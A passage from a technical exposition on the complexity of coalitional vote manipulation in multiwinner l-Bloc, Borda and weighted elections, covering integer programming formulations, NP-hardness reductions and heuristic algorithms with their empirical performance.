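The last set of constraints keeps s no higher than any manipulator's total. Maximising s therefore makes it equal to the lowest total, which is the value of the shortlist. This is the usual way to maximise a minimum with linear constraints. The program has at most u^r + 1 variables, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in r and u together by Lenstra's theorem.

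The variables must be whole numbers. Suppose three candidates tie for one seat and each of three manipulators likes a different pair of them. Whoever wins, one manipulator gets nothing, so the value is 0. The linear relaxation gives each candidate a third of the seat, so the value is 2/3.

### Fixing the lowest winning score

In general, candidates start from different honest scores, and the coalition has to work out which of them it can lift into the shortlist. The knapsack algorithm in the previous section relied on a fixed tie-breaking order, which cannot stand in for optimistic or pessimistic ties here. Bredereck and colleagues therefore count the tied candidates instead. An outer loop goes through every combination of three numbers:

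- z, the lowest final score on the shortlist;
- p, the number of *promoted* candidates, who have at most z honest approvals but finish above z;
- b, the number of *border* candidates, who finish on exactly z.

Candidates with more than z honest approvals are certain to win, and the promoted candidates win too. This leaves K seats for the border candidates, where K is k minus the number of certain winners minus p. If b = K, all the border candidates win without a tie. If b > K, they tie for the K seats. The algorithm skips combinations with K < 1 or b < K because they are impossible.

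Once z is fixed, each remaining candidate has a shortfall j, the number of approvals they need to reach z. A candidate with a shortfall of more than r is out of reach. The others fall into groups of candidates with the same type and the same shortfall, who are interchangeable. Let N(t, j) be the number of candidates of type t with shortfall j. With z = 5 in the example, A is certain to win, F is out of reach, and the other four candidates are each in a group of their own:

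| Candidate | Type | Shortfall j | Approvals to finish on 5 | Approvals to finish above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | impossible |

### Dividing the approvals

For each group, the program has a variable x(t, j) for the number of its members who finish on z and a variable y(t, j) for the number who finish above z. Two more variables count approvals. The coalition uses o approvals to get these candidates to the scores they need, and has e extra approvals left over. The first constraints make sure that the numbers of candidates are possible:

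- x(t, j) + y(t, j) ≤ N(t, j) for every group, because the program cannot choose more candidates than there are.
- x(t, 0) + y(t, 0) = N(t, 0) for every type. These candidates already have z honest approvals and cannot lose any, so they must finish on z or above it.
- y(t, r) = 0 for every type. A candidate r approvals short can reach z but not pass it, because no candidate can get more than one approval from each manipulator.
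- The x(t, j) add up to b, and the y(t, j) add up to p.

The next constraints account for all the approvals on the coalition's ballots. Each border candidate needs j approvals and each promoted candidate at least j + 1, so

- o = the sum over all groups of j · x(t, j) + (j + 1) · y(t, j)
- o + e = r·l.

The coalition must also be able to use up the e extra approvals without changing who finishes where. Let g be the number of candidates who are either certain to win or out of reach. Each of them can take r approvals. Candidates who are supposed to stay below z can take j − 1, because one more would put them on z. Promoted candidates can take another r − j − 1 on top of the j + 1 they have already been given. Border candidates cannot take any. This gives the constraint

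e ≤ r·g + the sum of (j − 1) · (N(t, j) − x(t, j) − y(t, j)) over groups with j ≥ 1 + the sum of (r − j − 1) · y(t, j) over all groups.

Bredereck and colleagues leave groups with j = 0 out of the last sum. This omission could make the program reject a combination that works, because candidates promoted from exactly z can also take r − 1 extra approvals.

These constraints guarantee valid ballots. They give no candidate more than r approvals, and the total is r·l, so the coalition can deal the approvals out to the manipulators in turn, as in the previous section.

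In the example, take z = 5, p = 0 and b = 1. A is certain to win, so one seat is left, and the one border candidate takes it. Each group has a single member, so write x_B for whether B finishes on 5, and so on. Nobody is promoted, so the program is to

- maximise s
- subject to: x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E = 1
- o = x_B + x_C + x_D + 2x_E, and o + e = 4
- e ≤ 4 + (1 − x_E)
- s ≤ x_C + x_E for manipulator 1, and s ≤ x_D + x_E for manipulator 2.

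The limit on e is 4 because A and F can each take two approvals. If E doesn't win, E can also take one approval harmlessly. Only x_E = 1 makes both manipulators' totals equal 1. It uses two approvals and leaves e = 2, within the limit of 4. The coalition can give both extra approvals to A, as in the ballots at the start of this section.

### Optimistic ties

If b is larger than K, the border candidates tie, and optimists can pick the K of them who suit the coalition best. The program does this with one more set of counts. Let X(t) be the total number of border candidates of type t, which is the sum of x(t, j) over all shortfalls, and let a(t) be the number of them who win seats. The constraints are

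- a(t) ≤ X(t) for every type, and the a(t) add up to K.

Let G(t) be the number of candidates of type t who are certain to win, and Y(t) the number who are promoted. Every manipulator's total must then be at least s:

- the sum over all types of v_i(t) · (G(t) + Y(t) + a(t)) ≥ s, for every manipulator i.

Because the program maximises s, it seats the border candidates who are best for the worst-off manipulator. Bredereck and colleagues also split a(t) by shortfall, but this doesn't change the answer, because a candidate's utility depends only on their type.

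### Pessimistic ties

For pessimists, s must be no higher than what each manipulator would get from the worst outcome of the tie. The worst outcome can differ between manipulators, so the program needs separate counts for each. Let d_i(t) be the number of border candidates of type t who win seats in the outcome that manipulator i likes least. As before, d_i(t) ≤ X(t), and the d_i(t) add up to K for each manipulator.

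These constraints do not yet force a bad outcome, because the program is maximising s and would choose each manipulator's favourite outcome. Suppose C and D tie for the second seat in the example. The program could count a seat for C in manipulator 1's total and a seat for D in manipulator 2's, and report a value of 1. No shortlist gives both manipulators 1 in this case, so the answer would be too high even for optimists.

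To find a manipulator's worst outcome, one fills the seats with the border candidates they like least, and moves on to a better type only when there is nobody left of any worse type. The program enforces this with two switches for every manipulator and type, each of which is 0 or 1. The switch used_i(t) must be 1 if any candidate of type t wins a seat in manipulator i's worst outcome. The switch full_i(t) can be 1 only if all the border candidates of type t do. With M a constant at least as large as the number of candidates, the constraints are:

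- d_i(t) ≤ M · used_i(t)
- X(t) − d_i(t) ≤ M · (1 − full_i(t))
- used_i(t) ≤ full_i(t′) whenever manipulator i gives type t a higher utility than type t′.

If used_i(t) is 0, the first constraint forces d_i(t) to be 0, and if it is 1, d_i(t) can take any possible value. If full_i(t) is 1, the second constraint forces d_i(t) to equal X(t). Under the third constraint, a tied candidate can get a seat only if all the tied candidates whom manipulator i likes less have seats too. Manipulator 1 gives D's type a lower utility than C's, so when C and D tie for the one seat, D gets it and manipulator 1's total is 0.

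Bredereck and colleagues set M to the number of honest voters, which is too small if a type can have more border candidates than there are voters. They also add constraints that set used_i(t) to 0 when d_i(t) is 0, and full_i(t) to 1 when every border candidate of type t wins a seat. The program doesn't need these constraints, because the switches can already take those values and any other choice makes the remaining constraints tighter.

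The final constraint gives each manipulator's total in their worst outcome:

- the sum over all types of v_i(t) · (G(t) + Y(t) + d_i(t)) ≥ s, for every manipulator i.

Bredereck and colleagues (2019) leave Y(t) out of this constraint, although they include promoted candidates in the optimistic version. Promoted candidates win seats however the tie breaks, so every manipulator's total has to include them. Otherwise, a manipulation whose only benefit came from promoted candidates would have a value of 0.

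### All the possible results in the example

The lowest winning score in the example can only be 4, 5 or 6. The coalition can reach eight combinations of z, p and b, and this table gives the best value it can get from each:

| z | p | b | A result with the best optimistic value | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | B, C and D tie for one seat | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | B, C, D and E tie for one seat | 1 | 0 |
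| 5 | 0 | 1 | E wins the second seat outright | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | C and E tie for one seat | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | C, D and E tie for one seat | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | A and C win | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | A, C and D tie for two seats | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | A finishes above 6, and C wins the other seat | 0 | 0 |

Sincere voting gives the row with z = 5 and b = 3. Optimists have no reason to change their votes, because no result is worth more than 1. Pessimists can get 1 only by making E the only candidate with 5 points. If both manipulators approve C and D, those two tie with A at 6 points. Optimists would expect C and D to win the two seats, but the tie could also be broken in favour of A and D, which would leave manipulator 1 with nothing.

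### How large the programs get

As in the earlier programs, the honest voters affect only the constants. With five manipulators and three different utilities, there are 243 types and six possible shortfalls, from 0 to 5, which makes 1,458 groups. The optimistic program has up to 3,162 variables, and the pessimistic program, with its counts and switches for each manipulator, has up to 6,564.

These are upper limits, and the program needs variables only for non-empty groups. With 50 candidates, at most 50 groups are non-empty, so the optimistic program has at most 153 variables and the pessimistic one at most 853. Grouping by type saves the most variables when there are many more candidates than types. For example, if three manipulators each sort hundreds of candidates into good and bad, there are only eight types.

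The number of variables in each program is bounded in terms of r and u, so Lenstra's theorem applies. Bredereck and colleagues count at most (n + r) · m² combinations of z, p and b, so the whole algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in r and u together, for both optimists and pessimists. With 1,000 honest voters, 50 candidates and five manipulators, there are at most about 2.5 million programs.

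Far fewer programs are necessary. A candidate's score cannot fall and can rise by at most r, so z must be between the kth-highest honest score and r more than that, which leaves r + 1 possible values. There is also no need to loop over p and b, because they appear only in linear constraints and the program can treat them as variables, with the extra conditions K ≥ 1 and b ≥ K. The coalition of five then has to solve only six programs, and the two manipulators in the example only three.

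If ties go to whichever candidate comes first in a fixed order, Bredereck and colleagues reuse the outer loop of the knapsack algorithm, which fixes the score z and the last winner w with that score. They split each group into candidates ahead of w in the order, who need j approvals to win, and candidates behind w, who need j + 1. One variable for each part counts its winners. The program has the same kind of limit on extra approvals and the same lower bound s on every manipulator's total, but doesn't need p, b or the switches. This version of the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in r and u together.

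## Two or more manipulators under the Borda count

Under l-Bloc, a coalition can concentrate its approvals on a few candidates, but a Borda ballot over m candidates gives points to all except the last, so the manipulators must also give points to candidates they want to lose. In this section the coalition wants its favourite, p, to win a single seat, and a tie for first place counts as a success.

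With one manipulator, the greedy rule of Bartholdi and colleagues finds a successful ballot whenever one exists. Under Borda, the rule ranks p first and then the rivals from lowest to highest honest score. If a successful ballot ranks a stronger rival above a weaker one, swapping the two leaves neither with more points than the stronger one had before, so p still wins.

Several manipulators can apply this rule one after another, each taking the earlier ballots into account. Suppose there are two honest ballots, c, a, b, p and b, c, a, p, which give a 3 points, b 4, c 5 and p 0. The first manipulator votes p, a, b, c, which puts all three rivals on 5 points and p on 3. Even if the second manipulator ranks p first, p reaches only 6 points, while the rival ranked second finishes on 7. The rule therefore needs a third manipulator, after which p wins with 9 points to 7 for each rival.

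Yet two manipulators can succeed. If one votes p, b, a, c and the other votes p, a, c, b, all four candidates finish on 6. The greedy rule fails because its first ballot makes the rivals level, so whichever rival gets the 2 points on the next ballot overtakes p.

It helps to work out in advance how many points each rival can take. If all n manipulators rank p first, p finishes on s(p) + n(m − 1), where s(p) is p's honest score. A rival c with honest score s(c) can therefore absorb at most

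g(c) = s(p) + n(m − 1) − s(c)

points from the coalition. This number is the rival's *gap*. In the example with n = 2, the gaps are 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. They add up to 6, and the two ballots have exactly 2 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 6 points to give to the rivals, so the coalition has no points to spare.

### Why two manipulators make the problem NP-hard

Researchers settled the complexity of this problem for most well-known voting rules before Borda. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, conjectured that the problem is NP-complete under Borda. In 2011 two groups independently proved that it is NP-hard even with two manipulators: Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, and Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*.

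Both proofs start from *Permutation Sum*, which Yu, Hoogeveen and J. K. Lenstra proved NP-complete in 2004 in a paper on scheduling. The input is a list of q whole numbers X₁, …, X_q that add up to q(q + 1). The question is whether two orderings of the numbers 1 to q, written one under the other, can have these column sums. For 3, 4, 5 the answer is yes, because 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 add up to 3, 4, 5.

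The reduction by Davies and colleagues turns such a list into an election with q + 3 candidates: p, a rival aᵢ for each number Xᵢ, one more rival b, and a filler candidate d. First place is worth q + 2 points. The honest voters give

- b exactly 2(q + 2) points more than p;
- each aᵢ exactly 2(q + 2) − Xᵢ points more than p;
- d no more points than p.

Two manipulators can add at most 2(q + 2) points to p's score, so p catches b only if both rank p first and b last. The gap of each aᵢ is then Xᵢ. Each manipulator must give the points 1 to q + 1 to the aᵢ and d. The gaps of the aᵢ add up to q(q + 1), so d must get q + 1 points on both ballots; otherwise the aᵢ together get too many points. Each manipulator therefore gives the aᵢ the points 1 to q in some order. Over the two ballots these points also add up to q(q + 1), so every aᵢ must receive exactly Xᵢ. Two such ballots exist exactly when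 the Permutation Sum instance has a solution. For the instance 3, 4, 5, the manipulators vote p, d, a₂, a₃, a₁, b and p, d, a₃, a₁, a₂, b.

Davies and colleagues produce these scores with pairs of honest ballots. To raise a candidate c, one voter ranks c first, d second and the others in some order. Another voter ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by c and then d. The pair gives c one point more than each of the others, and d one point less. For the list 3, 4, 5, this method needs 28 pairs, or 56 honest voters. Betzler and colleagues need only three honest voters, but their construction is more complicated and uses more filler candidates. Borda manipulation is therefore NP-hard even with five ballots, three honest and two manipulative, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters unless P equals NP.

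With two manipulators, the problem can be NP-hard only if there are at least three honest voters. Shen, Tang and Deng (2020), in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, show that two manipulators can always beat two honest voters. Each manipulator reverses one honest ballot and then moves p to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, so all candidates tie before the move, and the move can only help p. The same method works with any number of honest voters, so a coalition never has to be larger than the number of honest voters. Shen and colleagues also prove that the problem with two honest voters is NP-hard if one of their votes counts for more than one.

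### Counting positions instead of ballots

The general program for scoring rules has one variable for each ranking, which is 3,628,800 variables for ten candidates. A smaller program keeps track only of how often each candidate appears in each position. Let x(c, j) be the number of manipulators who put candidate c in position j, which is worth m − j points. The program is to

- minimise n
- subject to: for every candidate c, the x(c, j) over all positions j add up to n;
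- for every position j, the x(c, j) over all candidates c add up to n;
- x(p, 1) = n;
- for every rival c, s(c) plus the sum over j of (m − j) · x(c, j) is at most s(p) + (m − 1) · n;
- all variables are non-negative whole numbers.

The program has m² + 1 variables and 3m constraints, or 101 variables and 30 constraints for ten candidates. It also works for other scoring rules if m − j is replaced with the value of position j.

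Lenstra's theorem already implies that coalition manipulation is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates, m, but the larger program gives an enormous bound because m! appears in the exponent. Using the position counts reduces the exponent to order m². With the running time that Reis and Rothvoss proved for integer programs, the problem takes 2^O(m²) · (log m)^O(m²) steps, times a polynomial in the input length.

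### Splitting the counts into ballots

The program does not represent individual ballots, so we still need to show that every whole-number solution can be turned into valid ones. In the election with four candidates, one solution gives a scores of 2 and 1, b scores of 2 and 0, and c scores of 1 and 0. Assigning these scores to the manipulators in turn, which works for approvals, would make the first manipulator give 2 points to both a and b, which is not a valid Borda ballot.

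Davies and colleagues prove that a valid division always exists. The values x(c, j) can be drawn as a graph with the candidates on one side, the positions on the other, and x(c, j) parallel edges between candidate c and position j. The first two groups of constraints ensure that every candidate and every position has exactly n edges. A ballot is a *perfect matching* in this graph, a choice of edges that pairs each candidate with a different position.

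By Hall's theorem, a perfect matching exists if every set U of candidates has edges to at least |U| different positions. Here n · |U| edges leave U, and each position has only n edges, so they reach at least |U| positions. The resulting perfect matching is the first manipulator's ballot. Removing its edges leaves every candidate and position with n − 1 edges, so the same argument gives the next ballot, and so on until no edges are left.

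In the example, one matching pairs b with 2 points, a with 1 and c with 0, which gives the ballot p, b, a, c. The remaining edges give the ballot p, a, c, b.

Fast algorithms can find perfect matchings, so the splitting takes polynomial time. It stays fast for very large coalitions because many manipulators can cast the same ballot. At each step, the method can remove as many copies of a matching as the graph contains, which uses up all the edges between some candidate and some position. This can happen at most m² times, so a coalition of any size needs at most m² different ballots.

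### Where fractions mislead

Without the limits on the rivals' scores, the relaxation would always have a whole-number optimum, because the remaining constraints describe an ordinary assignment problem. With the limits, it may not, even for one manipulator. Suppose there are three rivals, each with a gap of 1. The relaxation gives each of them a third of each position, for (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point each, but a real ballot must give one of them 2 points, which exceeds the gap.

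The greedy rule handles that case, but nothing as simple is available for two manipulators. Take seven candidates and three honest ballots:

- a, d, e, f, b, p, c
- c, f, d, e, a, p, b
- b, e, f, d, c, p, a

The totals are 8 points each for a, b and c, 12 each for d, e and f, and 3 for p. If two manipulators rank p first, p has 15 points. Then a, b and c each trail p by 7 points, and d, e and f each trail by 3. These gaps add up to 30, exactly the number of points the two ballots give the rivals (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0, twice).

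The relaxation has a solution, shown here with the share of each position that a rival takes:

| | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of a, b, c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7 |
| Each of d, e, f | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 |

Every column adds up to 2 over the six rivals, and every rival has two positions in total.

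No two real ballots do this. Because there are no points to spare, every rival must receive exactly its gap. The 5 on each ballot can only go to a rival with a gap of 7, who then gets 2 points from the other ballot. The 4 on each ballot must also go to a rival with a gap of 7, who then gets 3 from the other. The two 5s and the two 4s therefore need four different rivals with a gap of 7, and there are only three.

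So p needs three manipulators. They can vote p > a > b > c > d > e > f, p > b > c > a > e > f > d, and p > c > a > b > f > d > e, and p then wins with 21 points to 20 each for a, b and c. The relaxation gives a smallest coalition of exactly 2, so rounding up still gives 2 instead of 3.

The fractions do describe something real, namely a larger election with the same proportions. If each honest ballot is cast by three voters, all the gaps triple for a coalition of six, and the shares of a third become whole numbers. These six ballots then make all seven candidates tie on 45 points:

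- p, a, b, d, c, e, f
- p, b, c, e, a, f, d
- p, c, a, f, b, d, e
- p, a, c, d, f, b, e
- p, b, a, e, d, c, f
- p, c, b, f, e, a, d

Three honest voters can hold off two manipulators, but nine honest voters with the same ballots cannot hold off six.

Checking the relaxation for a given n doesn't require a solver. The relaxation has a solution exactly when, for every t, the t smallest gaps add up to at least n · t(t − 1)/2. This is the least that n ballots can give to t rivals, so the condition is necessary, and a classical theorem about permutations shows that it is sufficient. In the example, the running totals of the gaps are 3, 6, 9, 16, 23 and 30, which meet the required totals of 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. If this test were exact for real ballots, sorting the numbers would solve Permutation Sum, and P would equal NP.

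Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, nevertheless state as a theorem that, under Borda, real ballots can produce any whole-number totals that pass an equivalent test on prefix sums and have the right overall sum. Totals of 1, 1, 1 for one ballot and 7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3 for two contradict the theorem, because they meet its conditions but no ballots produce them.

Configuration programs, which have a variable for each combination of points that a rival might receive, reject the second example because a gap of 7 then has to be filled by 5 + 2 or 4 + 3. Davies and colleagues mention a conjecture by Nordh that the problem with two manipulators can be solved in polynomial time when all the gaps are different, which they are not here.

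### Heuristics for finding a small coalition

Zuckerman and colleagues prove that if n manipulators can make p win, then Reverse, the greedy method from the start of this section, succeeds with at most n + 1 manipulators.

The proof defines a group G of strong rivals, starting with those who have the highest honest score and adding any rival whom the method ever ranks below a member of G. The members of G therefore fill the last places on every ballot, so they receive the smallest possible combined number of points from the ballots. If some coalition of n can make p win, p's final score must then be at least the average score in G. Everyone outside G, apart from p, finishes no higher than the lowest scorer in G. The long part of the proof shows that the leader of G finishes close enough to the average for one more ballot to put p ahead of everyone.

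If Reverse first succeeds with N manipulators, the smallest possible coalition thus has either N or N − 1 members. One integer program, with n fixed at N − 1, decides which. The NP-hardness of Borda manipulation comes entirely from deciding whether N − 1 manipulators suffice. For example, if two manipulators suffice, Reverse finds a manipulation with at most three in polynomial time, but deciding whether two suffice is NP-hard.

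Davies and colleagues designed two heuristics to try to close the gap. Both use the splitting theorem, so they choose only which points each rival receives, and matchings then turn these points into ballots. This lets them place all the large scores first, whereas Reverse must finish one ballot before starting the next.

*Largest Fit* ranks p first on every ballot and then assigns the remaining scores from largest to smallest. Each score goes to the rival with the lowest current total among those who have not yet received n scores. In the election with four candidates, it gives the 2s to a and b, the 1s to a and c, and the 0s to b and c. This is the optimal solution that Reverse misses.

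*Average Fit* divides each rival's remaining gap by the number of scores that rival still has to receive, and picks the rival with the largest result. That rival gets the largest remaining score that fits into its gap, or the largest remaining score if none fits.

Ignoring the number of scores still to come can make a heuristic use more manipulators than necessary. Suppose 720 honest voters all rank the candidates a, b, c, p. The only optimal coalition has 720 manipulators who all vote p, c, b, a, so every 2 goes to c, every 1 goes to b, and every candidate finishes on 2,160 points. Largest Fit starts by giving 2s to c, but once c has caught up with b, it divides the remaining 2s between them. It therefore needs at least 757 manipulators, and the excess grows in proportion to the electorate. Average Fit finds the optimal coalition because c always needs an average of 2 points per score still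 to come, and b only 1.

Average Fit is not always optimal either. Davies and colleagues used a computer search to find an eight-candidate election in which Average Fit needs one more manipulator than Largest Fit. They found no election in which Reverse beats Average Fit.

### How often the heuristics are optimal

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*, tested all three methods on elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 honest voters. They generated ballots in two ways. In the *impartial culture* model, each voter independently picks a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. In the *urn* model, voters draw rankings from an urn and return each ranking they draw with many extra copies, so later voters tend to agree with earlier ones. The second voter has about a one-half chance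 of casting the same ballot as the first.

To find the true optimum, they wrote the problem as a set of constraints for Gecode, a constraint solver. Such a solver tries values for the variables and uses the constraints to eliminate impossible ones, instead of relying on a linear relaxation as integer programming solvers do. With a limit of one hour per election, it found the optimum in 32,502 of 32,679 impartial culture elections and in all but one of 31,530 urn elections. This table gives the percentage of the solved elections in which each heuristic matched the optimum:

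| Elections | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, 4 candidates | 94.2 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Impartial culture, 128 candidates | 65.3 | 79.9 | 98.0 |
| Impartial culture, all sizes | 74.9 | 83.0 | 98.7 |
| Urn, 4 candidates | 93.3 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| Urn, 128 candidates | 64.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Urn, all sizes | 76.3 | 41.7 | 99.7 |

Average Fit was never worse than Reverse, so it never needed more than one extra manipulator in these elections. Largest Fit needed up to 14 extra in urn elections, where many honest voters agree with each other, as in the example with 720 voters. The percentages leave out the 177 impartial culture elections that Gecode couldn't solve in time, which may well be harder than the rest. Even if Average Fit failed in all of them, its share for that model would only fall from 98.7 to 98.1 per cent.

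Davies and colleagues conclude that NP-hardness may be only a weak barrier to manipulating Borda elections in practice. Their evidence is strong for random ballots, but they did not test the heuristics on ballots from real elections. Their result is compatible with the hardness proof, which relies on elections where the coalition must give the other candidates exactly as many points as they can receive without beating its preferred candidate. Random elections probably seldom meet this condition.

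The same heuristics do worse when a rule uses Borda scores to eliminate candidates. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recounts the ballots without them, and Nanson's rule removes everyone below the average score in each round. A candidate's points then depend on which candidates remain, so the position counts no longer determine the winner, and Davies and colleagues prove that manipulation is NP-hard even for a single manipulator. Because these rules are much harder to write as constraints, Davies and colleagues found the optimal coalitions by brute force in elections with five candidates and five honest voters. Average Fit was optimal in 76 to 80 per cent of these elections under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, compared with more than 99 per cent under Borda. Reverse also loses its guarantee, since under Baldwin's rule the number of extra manipulators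 it uses can grow in proportion to the number of voters, even with only seven candidates.

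## Coalitions whose votes have different weights

The programs for l-Bloc and Borda count how many manipulators do the same thing without recording which ones, which works because the manipulators' votes all count equally. In many elections, votes have different weights. A shareholder's vote counts in proportion to the number of shares held, and a parliamentary group that votes as a bloc has one vote per member. A voter with weight w counts as w voters who must all cast the same ballot.

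With three candidates, a coalition that ranks p first only has to decide who votes p, a, b and who votes p, b, a. If twenty manipulators have equal weight, only the size of each group affects the result, so there are 21 possibilities. If their weights differ, it also matters who is in each group, and there can be 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, note that n manipulators with equal weights have at most (n + 1)^(m!) combinations of ballots over m candidates. For any fixed m, this number is polynomial in n, so a coalition can try every combination under any rule whose winner is quick to compute. They prove that when votes have different weights, three candidates are enough to make manipulation NP-hard under many rules.

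### Dividing the coalition's weight equally

The veto rule is the simplest case. Each voter vetoes one candidate, and the candidate with the smallest total weight of vetoes wins. Suppose the honest voters have vetoed only p, with a total weight of 6. No manipulator should veto p, so each vetoes a or b. Then p wins or ties for first place if a and b each receive vetoes with a total weight of at least 6.

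A coalition with weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 can give a and b 6 vetoes each if the two voters of weight 3 veto a and the other three veto b. A coalition with weights 5, 3, 2, 2 also has a total weight of 12, but no group of its members adds up to 6. Its most even split is 7 to 5, which leaves one rival with fewer vetoes than p.

Deciding whether such a split exists is the *Partition* problem, in which whole numbers that add up to 2K are to be divided into two groups that each add up to K. Richard Karp proved it NP-complete in 1972. Any such list of numbers can be turned into a veto election with one manipulator per number, weighted by that number, and honest voters who veto p with total weight K. The coalition can succeed exactly when the list can be divided equally, so manipulation is at least as hard as Partition. If p has to win outright, the honest voters' total weight should be K − 1 instead.

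Conitzer and colleagues prove that weighted manipulation is NP-complete for every scoring rule with three candidates except plurality. Under Borda, for example, each manipulator who ranks the preferred candidate p first must give points to the rival ranked second, and the coalition may have to divide these points equally between the two rivals to keep both below p. Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra showed that, for scoring rules with any fixed number of candidates, weighted manipulation is easy if all positions after the first are worth the same, and NP-complete otherwise (recounted in Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, 2008).

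### How many candidates each rule needs

Conitzer and colleagues studied two goals, making a favoured candidate win and preventing a disliked candidate from winning, no matter who wins instead. For each voting rule, they found the smallest number of candidates at which the problem becomes NP-complete. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time for any number of candidates.

| Rule | Who wins | Electing a favourite | Blocking an enemy |
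|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | highest total of points | hard from 3 | easy |
| Veto | fewest vetoes | hard from 3 | easy |
| Instant runoff | last one left after repeatedly eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places | hard from 3 | hard from 3 |
| Plurality with runoff | winner of a second round between the top two | hard from 3 | hard from 3 |
| Copeland | most pairwise wins minus losses | hard from 4 | easy |
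| Maximin | best result in its own worst pairwise contest | hard from 4 | easy |
| Randomised cup | winner of a knockout tournament drawn after the vote | hard from 7 | not classified |
| Cup | winner of a knockout tournament drawn before the vote | easy | easy |
| Plurality | most first places | easy | easy |

The weights cause difficulty only when the manipulators have to vote differently from one another. Under Copeland and maximin with three candidates, and under the randomised cup with up to six, Conitzer and colleagues show that if any manipulation works, then one works in which all the manipulators cast the same ballot. The coalition can therefore act as one heavy voter and try every ballot. This is no longer true for Copeland and maximin with four candidates. In the Copeland election used in their proof, the honest votes settle every pairwise contest except the one between a and b,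 and p wins outright only if those two tie, so the coalition must put exactly half its weight on each side. This proof works only if a tie for first place doesn't count as a success, but their other proofs work either way.

Preventing a disliked candidate h from winning is easy under the rules that give each candidate a score, because moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers its score. For each other candidate c, the coalition checks whether h is stopped when all its members rank c first and h last. If this fails for every c, no other coalition votes can stop h, so m − 1 counts of the votes are enough.

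Instant runoff has no such shortcut, because helping one rival can eliminate another whose supporters then transfer to h. Suppose the honest votes are 47 for h > a > b, 36 for a > h > b, and 36 for b > h > a. If h survives the first round, h wins, because the eliminated rival's 36 honest votes all go to h. The coalition must therefore raise both a and b above 47 in the first round, which takes at least 12 votes each. A coalition with weights 6, 6, 4, 4, 4 can do this, but one with weights 10, 6, 4, 4 cannot, although both have a total weight of 24.

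### One variable per manipulator and ballot

An integer program for weighted voters can have a variable x(i, r) for each manipulator i and each ballot r, equal to 1 if i casts r and 0 otherwise. For a scoring rule, the program is to find values such that

- for every manipulator i, the x(i, r) over all ballots r add up to 1;
- for every rival c, c's honest total plus the sum of wᵢ · (points r gives c) · x(i, r) is at most p's final total.

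Here wᵢ is the weight of manipulator i. If everyone ranks p first, there are (m − 1)! ballots, so the program has n · (m − 1)! variables. In the veto example, let aᵢ be 1 if manipulator i vetoes a and bᵢ be 1 if they veto b. The constraints are

- aᵢ + bᵢ = 1 for every i
- the sum of wᵢ · aᵢ is at least 6
- the sum of wᵢ · bᵢ is at least 6.

The relaxation has a solution for both coalitions, so solving it doesn't distinguish them, although only the second has a whole-number solution. With weights 5, 3, 2, 2, the voter of weight 5 vetoes a, the voter of weight 3 and one voter of weight 2 veto b, and the last voter's veto is split equally between a and b. Each rival then has vetoes of weight 6. With weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, the relaxation can also split a voter of weight 2, which gives each rival vetoes of weight 3 + 2 + 1.

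The relaxation doesn't help much during branching either. After a solver has fixed some of the manipulators' vetoes, it can still split the remaining weight to bring both rivals to exactly 6, as long as neither has already received more than 6. The relaxation therefore rules out a branch only once one rival has received more than half of the coalition's weight. A solver that relies on this bound alone may have to explore a number of branches that grows exponentially with the size of the coalition.

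Adding a few voters is enough to turn a fractional solution into real ballots. *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation* (Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, 2010) treats the rivals as jobs and the positions below first place as machines that run at different speeds. A manipulator's weight is the length of time the machines run, and a job that switches machines partway through corresponds to a manipulator splitting their vote. Known scheduling algorithms find a solution with few such switches, and each switch requires at most one extra manipulator. If the coalition can succeed, the method finds successful ballots for the coalition plus at most m − 2 extra manipulators, each with at most half the weight of the heaviest member.

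With three candidates, that means one extra voter. In the example, the split voter can veto a, which gives a 7 vetoes and b 5. One extra voter of weight 1 then vetoes b. For Borda, Zuckerman and colleagues had already shown that the greedy method Reverse needs at most one extra manipulator, whose weight may have to equal that of the heaviest coalition member.

### Small weights

Partition is NP-hard only because the numbers can be very long. If they are small, a coalition can work through its members one at a time and record every total weight of vetoes that a could have received so far. For the coalition 5, 3, 2, 2 the lists are:

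| After the voter of weight | Possible totals for a |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 |

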